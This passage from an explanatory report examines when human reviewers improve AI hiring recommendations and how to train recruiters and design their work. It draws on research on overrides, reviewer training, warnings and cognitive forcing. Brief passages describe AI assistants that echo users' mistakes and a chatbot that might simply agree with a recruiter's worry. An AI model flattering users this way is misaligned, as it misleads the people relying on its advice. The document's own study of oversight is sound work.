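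The same thing happens in other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine, business and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI recognised 73% of fake hotel reviews, people recognised 55%, and the two together recognised 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together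 reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Better AI hasn't removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from a small minority of the results, because few studies tested the AI by itself, and the effects varied widely. An employer can't use an average across so many tasks to predict how its own reviewers would do, but the average does show that combining people with AI isn't automatically the best option.

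### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple rules long before anyone used AI to screen résumés. An expert can form an overall impression from an applicant's test results, interview ratings and work history, or the employer can score each item and add up the scores using the same weights for every applicant.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of this comparison. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

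| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts predicted less well than the formula, even though they knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information about the applicants. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring 30% of applicants could make 25% fewer correct hiring decisions by relying on expert judgement instead of the formula.

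The main reason is inconsistency. A recruiter might give a lot of weight to qualifications for one applicant and to personality for the next. Sometimes he would have a good reason, but in research that Kuncel and colleagues review, such adjustments added little or nothing to accuracy on average. Researchers can work out the weights an expert seems to use, apply them consistently, and get better predictions than the expert does.

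Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) describe this finding as robust in both employment and education, yet practitioners seldom use formulas.

Research on formulas doesn't prove that any AI tool beats a recruiter. Kuncel and colleagues studied rules that treated every applicant alike, whereas some language models change their preference between two résumés when the order changes, the same inconsistency that makes human judgement worse. Many of the formulas also relied on human work, including interviews and ratings of how applicants had handled realistic work exercises. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it.

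AI trained for personnel selection has done better than chatbots used for general résumé screening. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies of machine learning in selection. The systems agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and they predicted job performance at least as well as existing procedures. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with performance, or 0.4 after statistical corrections. That leaves most of the differences in performance unexplained, so a reviewer could in principle add a lot, but it is difficult to do so reliably.

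Evidence from real hires supports the same conclusion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could make exceptions to its ratings. After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed longer. But recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a recruiter's exception rate was associated with about 6% less time in the job.

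A recruiter might make exceptions because the green applicants happened to be weak. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at higher-rated applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but who started work in a later month. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed in the job roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red one. The exceptions also brought no clear gain in output per hour.

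The companies didn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. The work was also simple and solitary. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private knowledge to be worth more in skilled jobs, and they cite research that found managers' discretion over performance appraisals valuable in a skilled profession. This is a reason not to apply the result directly to a payroll manager or to appraisals of existing staff.

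### Knowledge of the job and facts the AI doesn't have

Defenders of human review often point to an experienced recruiter's knowledge of the job, but that knowledge seems to do more good before the scoring starts. Joan Pryce's recruiter may understand payroll very well, but the experts in the studies by Kuncel and colleagues also knew the jobs, and a formula did better. A recruiter who spots the rubric line about continuous experience can correct it once. Every applicant with a career break then gets a fairer score, and he doesn't have to notice and override each one.

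Extra information is a better reason for overriding a recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines staff who answered calls about possible child neglect or abuse and decided which to investigate. They used a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated because of a fault, so the researchers could compare the score on the screen with the correct one. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They evidently used other information to recognise the more serious cases.

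These staff had information from the call, whereas a recruiter reading the same résumé as the AI may have nothing extra. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of student advising in which about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly relied on information that the algorithm didn't have. This also gives some support to the value of context, but according to the paper, experts' discretion doesn't always correct mistakes.

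Research on bail shows how much people differ in using such information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an attempt to explain why some judges did better. When researchers gave a statistical model extra facts from the case files, such as aggravating circumstances, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The successful judges may have been better at picking out the facts that mattered, but with only 62 judges, the evidence is tentative.

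For a recruiter, the equivalent skill is getting relevant evidence and knowing what it means. He could phone Joan and ask how she closed the last payroll year. Her answer would give him new information about the job, which another reading of her résumé would not.

The AI can supply new evidence too. In field experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw reports of interviews conducted by AI and others saw only résumés. Recruiters with the reports shortlisted more people who later passed an interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know which group the candidates came from. Among finalists whose résumé scores were below the maximum for the role, 62% of those chosen with the report had at least mid-level ratings in all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen from résumés alone. The reports clearly helped the recruiters, but the comparison doesn't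 show that the recruiters improved on the reports, or that the candidates who passed the interview would do the job well.

### Unlawful criteria and unusual cases

An accurate recommendation may still be unlawful, as with the discriminatory AI in the Joint Research Centre experiment. A reviewer who rejects such a recommendation should get credit for catching a problem.

Even a reviewer who knows the law may miss a breach when he sees one file at a time, because the pattern is visible only across many applicants. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Some people correct single outputs, while others monitor the system's results over time and can have it changed. Finding and removing an unlawful criterion is also more reliable than asking every reviewer to compensate for it.

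Recruiters can make an AI's results fairer in some settings. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares candidates recommended by an AI, found by recruiters themselves, or chosen with both. On the paper's measure of gender fairness, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, recruiters' selections from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters' manual searches scored 0.813. Recruiters who used recommendations and then searched for themselves produced the fairest sets. However, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives examples of human discretion making results less fair. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

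Unusual cases are the best argument for keeping the power to override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that people may need this power when the data contain errors or a case has features that make a general rule unreliable. For example, software might classify an applicant's temporary payroll job as unemployment. A recruiter can prove the mistake by checking the dates, even if he is no better than the AI at judging applicants overall.

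Limiting overrides to faults like this can make a reviewer useful even if he catches few mistakes. In the earlier example, the AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose that 20 of them come from misread facts. A reviewer who corrects 16 of those, ignores the other 80 mistakes and wrongly overrides two correct recommendations has a catch rate of only 16%. But his false override rate is about 0.2%, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.4%. The earlier reviewer, who caught 35% of the mistakes, reduced accuracy to 84.5%.

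Recruiters who trust their instincts can nearly always find something special about an applicant they like, so every case may start to look unusual. A useful test is whether the recruiter can name a fact, show where it came from, and explain why it matters for this job. The recruiter should also treat other applicants with the same feature in the same way. If he moves Joan up because recent temporary work counts as recent experience, the next applicant with a recent temporary job should benefit too.

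Kuncel and colleagues argue that when a job changes and a formula becomes out of date, an expert should adjust the formula's weights. Some people argue that employers need expert judgement instead, but Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence that changes in jobs had made it more accurate. Adjusting the weights seems right for gradual change, but if new tax rules make a certificate essential overnight, somebody who knows the field still has to notice and update the rubric.

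### Someone to answer for the decision

A reviewer who does not make decisions more accurate may still be useful, because applicants may want a person who can hear an objection, explain a rejection and correct it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human made the decision instead of AI alone. This effect was larger than that of a right to appeal, a chance to opt out of AI, or an audit for bias.

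People may prefer a human decision because they expect it to be more accurate, but the evidence above suggests that this expectation could be wrong. Their preference is still a reason to have someone accountable for the decision, though it doesn't justify letting that person change scores on a hunch.

A signature doesn't guarantee accountability either. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Judges probably risked less blame for being lenient when they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. A recruiter could similarly point to a low score to avoid blame for rejecting Joan. Gaube and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, in which an employer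 holds someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

To answer for a decision, the recruiter needs to know which evidence affected the decision, whether that evidence was true and whether the law allowed its use. This requires domain expertise, even if the recruiter would never predict performance better than the AI.

### Expertise worth keeping as AI improves

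The table lists the skills that seem likely to remain useful. The list is a judgement based on the evidence above, because no study has tracked how the value of recruiters' skills changed as AI improved.

| Expertise | How a reviewer uses it | Why it stays useful with a better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing jobs and setting criteria | Removes the rubric line that penalises career breaks | An accurate score for the wrong thing is still wrong |
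| Collecting evidence | Asks Joan about the tax year-end or sets a sample payroll problem | The answer may not exist anywhere in the AI's data |
| Checking facts against their source | Finds that the software misread her employment dates | Rare mistakes still matter, and a documented correction carries little risk of a false override |
| Employment law and fairness | Questions a criterion that screens out one group, and checks results across applicants | Better predictions can come from unlawful criteria |
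| Assessment methods and basic statistics | Compares the AI's accuracy with that of people and of a simple formula | Somebody has to decide whether the new version deserves more trust |
| Explaining and reconsidering decisions | Gives Joan the real reason for a rejection and can reverse it | She is entitled to take up an error with a person who can fix it |

The skill that loses the most value is re-ranking ordinary applicants by overall impression, using the same information the AI had. The evidence for human judgement is weakest here, though recruiters may be proud of this skill. If an AI has proved more accurate than recruiters on applicants like the employer's own, the recruiter should keep its rankings and spend the time on interviews, criteria and missing facts.

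The reviewer still needs to read résumés. He can't recognise when the AI has misread a job history if he no longer knows what a normal one looks like, and the employer can't tell whether the AI is still better than its recruiters if none of them can judge applicants without it. He probably needs much less practice than he would get without AI, but it should include low-ranked and unusual applicants.

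How much to rely on the AI also depends on the task. An employer might sensibly accept an AI's scores for a standard test taken by thousands of graduates, but rely more on people to fill a specialist post that comes up once in five years, because there may be too few past hires to show whether the AI works. In promotion and appraisal, a manager should present what she knows from working with someone as specific evidence about the work, not as an overall impression, because relying on their own overall impressions made experts less accurate in selection.

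## Training reviewers to judge and challenge recommendations

Reviewer training should cover the job and the applicants first, then the AI. The best-supported part is an old method for teaching assessors to apply a common standard. Warnings about AI errors and short courses on AI have had more mixed results. They often change what people know, how confident they feel or how much they check, without improving their decisions.

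Employers need to distinguish between those effects. Suppose the food manufacturer sends Martin, the recruiter handling Joan Pryce's application, on a course. It might teach him that her score of 61 isn't a probability and make him more confident that he could spot a bad ranking. But if he still phones the same 15 people, the training hasn't changed his decisions or helped Joan.

Martin's training has six steps. Their order is a proposal that draws on research into the separate parts, and the programme as a whole has not been tested.

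1. Analyse the job and fix the criteria.
2. Score applicants without the AI, against a standard shared with other assessors.
3. Learn how this particular system fails.
4. Practise on cases with known errors.
5. Get feedback on both missed errors and needless overrides.
6. Rehearse a written objection.

### Fixing the criteria and the weights

Martin first asks the head of finance what the payroll manager does each month, what changes at the end of the tax year, and which mistakes would cost the company most. After this conversation, he drops the line about continuous recent experience from the AI's rubric.

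They agree on four criteria and decide how much each one counts. The table shows them, with the points Martin later gives Joan from her résumé.

| Criterion | Points available | Joan's points | Martin's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has run payroll for a similar number of staff | 40 | 40 | Nine years at a firm of similar size |
| Has handled a tax year-end | 30 | 24 | Several in her old job, one in her temporary job |
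| Knows the current payroll rules | 20 | 12 | A year back in payroll, but no recent course |
| Answers staff queries and corrects errors | 10 | 4 | One line on her résumé |
| Total | 100 | 80 | |

A structured decision rule applies the same criteria and weights to every applicant. Martin has to learn to stick to it, because inconsistency was the main reason that experts did worse than formulas. He could rank ten old applications by overall impression, then score them criterion by criterion and look for places where he treated the same evidence differently.

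Reviewers also have to learn what they may change. They may correct a fact or propose new weights for all applicants, but they may not add eight points to one applicant's total because she seems promising.

The research on formulas supports using such a rule, but it doesn't show how best to teach one or whether recruiters would keep to it after the course. Since practitioners seldom use formulas despite the evidence for them, trainers may have to overcome reluctance as well as teach the skill.

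### Learning a common standard

Martin and a colleague could agree on the criteria and still disagree about what deserves 12 points out of 20. Frame-of-reference training addresses this by teaching assessors what each level of a scale looks like. A trainer defines each criterion and describes weak, middling and strong examples. The assessors then rate a practice case, compare their ratings, and hear why an expert would give it a particular score. A session can take as little as 45 minutes.

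Martin practises on ten applications from the last payroll vacancy, without seeing the AI's scores. He gives one applicant 4 points out of 20 for knowledge of the rules, because she last worked in payroll three years ago. His colleague gives her 14, because she passed a payroll exam last spring, which Martin had overlooked. They disagree on another application even though both have read all of it, so the head of finance has to decide how much a temporary job counts.

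Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, found that this method improves rating accuracy. Their meta-analysis included more than four times as many studies as the previous one, from 1994. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tried to separate the effects of the method's parts, using a stricter comparison group than earlier studies had. They found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Martin should therefore spend much of his session rating applicants.

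Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to experts' ratings. If the experts wrongly mark people down for career breaks, the training will teach reviewers to do the same. In experiments with students, the training has also helped more with recognising weak performance than strong. That is a drawback for Martin, whose problem is a good applicant far down the list.

Much of the research on this method concerns performance appraisal, so it applies better to managers rating their staff than to recruiters reading résumés. It doesn't show what happens when assessors see an AI score beside their own.

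### Finding out where the system goes wrong

Martin can't work out from general knowledge about AI whether this particular software misreads temporary jobs. To find out, his trainer can take old résumés, change one thing at a time and run them through the software again. One copy has a different layout, another has a career break, and a third lacks a required qualification. Martin sees each pair of scores, then predicts how the software will score the next pair.

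Asking Martin for predictions is a good check on what he has learned. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes measuring this kind of teaching by whether people can predict a large language model's errors, instead of only by how accurate the person and the model are together. It also reports that an earlier method of teaching people about AI failures didn't work for language models. One possible reason is that some descriptions of a failure are harder to apply to a new question than others. Martin would find a rule such as "it struggles with unusual careers" hard to use, and "it reads agency work as a gap when the résumé names only the agency" much easier.

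He would need to repeat the exercise when the vendor updates the software, because otherwise he might use an old list of weaknesses and look for errors the software no longer makes.

### What AI literacy courses change

Most employers would find it easier to buy a general AI course than one about their own system. Research on general AI courses for people without technical backgrounds has found clearer effects on what participants say about themselves than on the decisions they make.

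In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took part in a role-play about how a language model learns. They rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in the control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, so the role-play probably didn't cause the drop. Higher self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, since the HR managers were overconfident about their AI literacy. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* similarly reports that AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their performance more than novices did.

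*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how pupils handled a language model's answers in science tasks. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of the 116 pupils attended a two-hour workshop on how these models work and fail, and on habits such as asking follow-up questions. In the tasks, 59% of trained pupils asked follow-up questions to get a better response, compared with 28% of the others. The trained pupils also judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct. Their confidence about AI didn't predict how well they used it.

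Judging answers is close to what reviewers do, but asking an AI follow-up questions can mislead them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) examines why, using an experiment in which people ranked items by their importance for survival with help from an AI assistant. The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes. People who began with a better ranking ended with a better one, and an AI literacy lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final rankings.

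Martin could run into the same problem if he asked a chatbot about Joan and mentioned that her career break worried him. The chatbot might agree, and he would mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. A course that taught him only to write better prompts would help him get a better-worded version of the same answer. He would still need to know payroll work to notice the mistake.

Longer training doesn't necessarily protect professionals either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The doctors then diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to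 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. But even after 20 hours of training, including critical evaluation, doctors did substantially worse when some of the recommendations were wrong.

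A later trial with 72 doctors trained in AI added cues to the screen, including a coloured rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without. Because the cues were part of the tool, the result suggests that reviewers shouldn't have to rely on training alone.

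### A short lesson that produced distrust

Teaching people about AI's limitations can also make them reject good advice. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this on 36 final-year school students in Estonia. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT, and 19 also read an explanation of how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. They spent about four minutes reading.

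The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. They could accept each answer or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves.

| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a correct answer | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Students who had read the longer text accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers and rejected more of its correct ones, but only the second difference was statistically significant. They correctly accepted or rejected answers 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the other students. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 61% and 74%.

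These percentages are rough because there were so few students, and Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. Still, the students' self-ratings suggest a weakness in the lesson. Those who read the longer text felt significantly better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations and risks. They may have become generally uneasy about its answers without knowing which ones to doubt.

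Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice brought no overall improvement in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), which describes four experiments with 131 people. The participants sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones, first alone and later with AI advice. Some read an instruction to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice. They gained less from correct advice, and any extra protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

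### Telling people about errors and responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested warnings in a hiring task. The 93 participants, mostly psychology and business students, had an average age of 23, and ten reported some experience of HR work. Each played an HR professional filling two posts, a head of marketing and a branch manager for a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants.

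A dashboard that supposedly used AI rated the applicants. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each post. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' details.

Everyone read general information about the dashboard. One group also read about how the AI processed applications, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check the assessments. Another group also read that EU data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. An asterisk in the table marks a significant difference from the group that read only the general information.

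| | General information | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rating pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detailed rating pages opened, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second post | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
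| Own rating of decision quality, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The warning made people look at more information and feel better about their choices, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. An employer who measured only clicks or satisfaction would have thought the training worked. The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible but didn't significantly affect their searching or their choices.

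The paper nevertheless recommends warnings as a way to improve decisions. It bases this on a correlation, since people who opened more of the applicants' details tended to choose better. But careful people may do both, with or without a warning. For the second post, the only significant increase in searching was in reading chatbot transcripts about personality, which had at most a weak relationship with good choices.

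The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five. The warning also came with an instruction to check, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Two analyses of what looks like one experiment

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither prompt changed the link between information search and selection quality. This result and the finding that warnings increase checking almost certainly come from the same experiment, although they seem at first to conflict. The two papers share five authors, and the number of participants, their ages, their degree subjects, the dashboard and the two posts all match. An employer shouldn't count them as two independent tests.

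Both papers can be right because they differ mainly in the question they address. Kupfer and colleagues asked whether a warning made people search more or choose better, while Malin and colleagues asked whether it changed how much a given pattern of searching helped. Suppose a warning leads Martin to open twice as many files, and each file is as useful to him as before. The warning has increased his searching without changing the link between searching and the quality of his choices.

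The two papers also used different data. Each participant made two selections, 186 in all, but Malin and colleagues left out 31 in which the person hadn't opened any applicant's details. All 31 contained errors. In these selections, participants relied entirely on the dashboard's overview, which a warning should prevent, so leaving them out could hide some of the warning's benefit. To measure quality, Kupfer and colleagues counted the suitable applicants among the five, while Malin and colleagues based their measure on the number of applicants a participant had placed too high.

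In the remaining 155 selections, people who spread their attention evenly across the applicants did better than those who concentrated on a few. In the first task, 36 participants examined the applicant at the top of the AI's list more than any other. Martin can learn from this to give every applicant the same basic check before he looks more closely at any of them.

In one comparison in the later paper, people who received the error warning scored 0.054 higher on a quality scale that runs to 1, equivalent to about one fewer bad choice in every four shortlists of five. The effect was no longer significant once the analysis included how many detail pages people had opened, which is what one would expect if the warning worked by making them search more. But the analysis appears to treat two selections by the same person as independent, which can overstate the strength of the evidence. It is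 therefore unclear whether the warning improved anyone's choices.

Warnings have worked better on an easier task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. In their first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time relied on its errors less than those told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also made people less likely to copy the AI's bias when they later worked without it. But in the third experiment, people with AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

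In that task, a suspicious person could see the answer by looking again, but Martin has to know what to look for. Telling him how often the software is wrong, instead of how often it is right, would still take no extra effort.

### Practice with known errors

Martin may learn more from encountering an error than from reading about one. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments with simulated industrial systems, in which people who had experienced failures during training checked the system more afterwards. Their own results show that more checking doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. According to Vicente and Matute, people who see an AI fail early can become too reluctant to use it, so the practice set should include plenty of correct recommendations.

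Martin gets 40 applications for past vacancies. The trainer and two experienced payroll managers have agreed on the right answer for each, and the software's recommendation is wrong in ten. These errors were planted to match the weaknesses Martin studied. In one case the software has misread employment dates, in another it has overlooked a missing certificate, and in a third the interview summary contradicts the transcript. Martin records his own judgement of each applicant before he sees the recommendation.

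Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) used a similar exercise with 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a practice case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than both these groups did. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teaching staff lead a discussion after such cases. The study had no comparison group, so its results don't show that the exercise made anyone a better judge of AI advice.

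### Feedback on needless overrides

At first, Martin corrects six of the ten errors but also changes six of the 30 correct recommendations. The employer therefore ends up with as many right decisions as the software would have made alone.

If the trainer discussed only the four errors the reviewer missed, the reviewer would probably become more suspicious and override even more recommendations. The trainer also has to discuss the six good recommendations he wrongly overrode. In four of those, he had marked an applicant down because the résumé seemed too polished, which had nothing to do with the criteria. After the discussion, he tries 40 new cases.

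| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations changed, out of 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Right decisions after review, out of 40 | 30 | 34 |

In this invented example, Martin hasn't become any better at finding errors. The whole improvement comes from leaving good recommendations alone.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right 75% of the time and overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Giving people more detailed advice with explanations made them accept more advice, both right and wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart.

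*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who were told the right answers matched their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds. It also notes that such feedback is often late or missing in practice. This is clearly true of hiring, so training may be one of the few places where Martin can learn that he was wrong to reject a recommendation.

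A few practice cases with feedback probably won't be enough. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got feedback on their practice applications but still rejected many correct recommendations later. Nobody went through their reasons with them. Martin's trainer should go through his reasons with him, and Martin will also need regular practice afterwards.

A quarter of the recommendations in the practice set are wrong. If the real software makes far fewer mistakes, Martin may expect too many errors in his actual work. His trainer should tell him that the set contains extra errors and give him the best available estimate of the real rate.

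### Rehearsing the objection

Martin can now put Joan's case to his manager. He drafts it in four sentences:

> The software ranks Joan Pryce 31st and lists limited recent experience. Her résumé shows a year of current payroll work, including a tax year-end. The head of finance asked for knowledge of the current rules, not unbroken employment. Please add her to the phone interviews and let me recheck everyone who lost points on this line.

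The draft includes a fact, its source, its relevance to the job, and a request for a specific change that would also cover other applicants.

The trainer then plays a busy manager. She points out that the software is usually right, that 15 other people rank between Joan and the phone list, and that the head of finance wants names by Friday. Martin has to answer without exaggerating what he knows. In some rehearsals the evidence should turn out to be weak, so he also practises withdrawing an objection.

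The case for this step is inferred from research on how people make and defend decisions. In *Check the box!*, participants who expected to explain their reasoning didn't check significantly more, so a general demand for justification may achieve little. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability improved performance when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. Martin's manager should therefore ask what he checked and how it relates to the job. Rehearsal won't help him if she always refuses to change the ranking.

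### Students, doctors and working recruiters

Martin is a working recruiter, but hardly any participants in the experiments on warnings, AI courses and practice cases were recruiters. Most were students, and the professionals who took AI courses were doctors. Frame-of-reference training has a longer record, but as a way to improve ratings, not to correct an AI. The arguments for analysing the job, teaching a decision rule and rehearsing objections rest on related research, not on trials of those steps with HR staff. The study in which some participants took a bias test before screening applicants also used members of the general public, and its results were tentative.

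Experienced recruiters might need a different emphasis. A course designed to make trusting students more suspicious could harm HR professionals like those in Italy and Germany, who already ignored much good advice. An employer with enough recruiters could train half of them first, then compare both halves' catch rates and false override rates on the same unseen cases.

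## Organising work so that reviewers keep using their judgement

Reviewers are more likely to use their own judgement if they have to record it before they see the AI's recommendation. In experiments, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also tended to make them less likely to follow good advice, so their decisions were seldom more accurate overall. An employer therefore has to decide where this step is worth the time, and arrange the rest of the job so that reviewers who disagree with the AI can act on their disagreement.

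Training alone won't keep reviewers using their judgement. Suppose Martin, Joan Pryce's recruiter, comes back from his course to software that shows the AI's ranking first, a target of 60 applications an hour and a manager who never changes the order. He will have little chance to use what he learned.

The table shows seven choices his employer has to make. The starting points are suggestions, and nobody has tested them as a package.

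| Choice | Starting point | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | The reviewer, on a sample of cases and on close calls | Reviewers may dismiss good advice | Several experiments, few with HR staff |
| How many cases reviewers handle unaided | 5% | Five hours a month for 2,000 applications | Indirect |
| Who approves the rubric | The recruiter and the hiring manager, line by line | About half an hour per vacancy | Research on formulas, one reported mistake |
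| How long a review gets | Long enough to open the evidence | Fewer full reviews | Mixed |
| When reviewers give reasons | For every override and some acceptances | Typing, and stock phrases | Weak |
| Who hears an objection | A named person who can change the ranking | Delay | Case studies |
| How juniors gain experience | They score first, then compare | Senior recruiters' time | Experiments outside HR |

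### Judging before seeing the AI's view

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to adjust from that number, an effect called anchoring. If Martin sees Joan's 61 points, he may wonder whether she deserves 65 and never consider 80. Making him enter his own score first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they have to think.

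Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

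| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the questions the AI got right. Even with forcing, they did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

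Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do better when the AI was wrong with designs they liked less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in AI-assisted writing. People found a "what if" design more helpful, but a design focused on assumptions reduced overreliance more and didn't add to their mental load. An employer that chose a screen by asking recruiters which they preferred could easily pick a less effective one.

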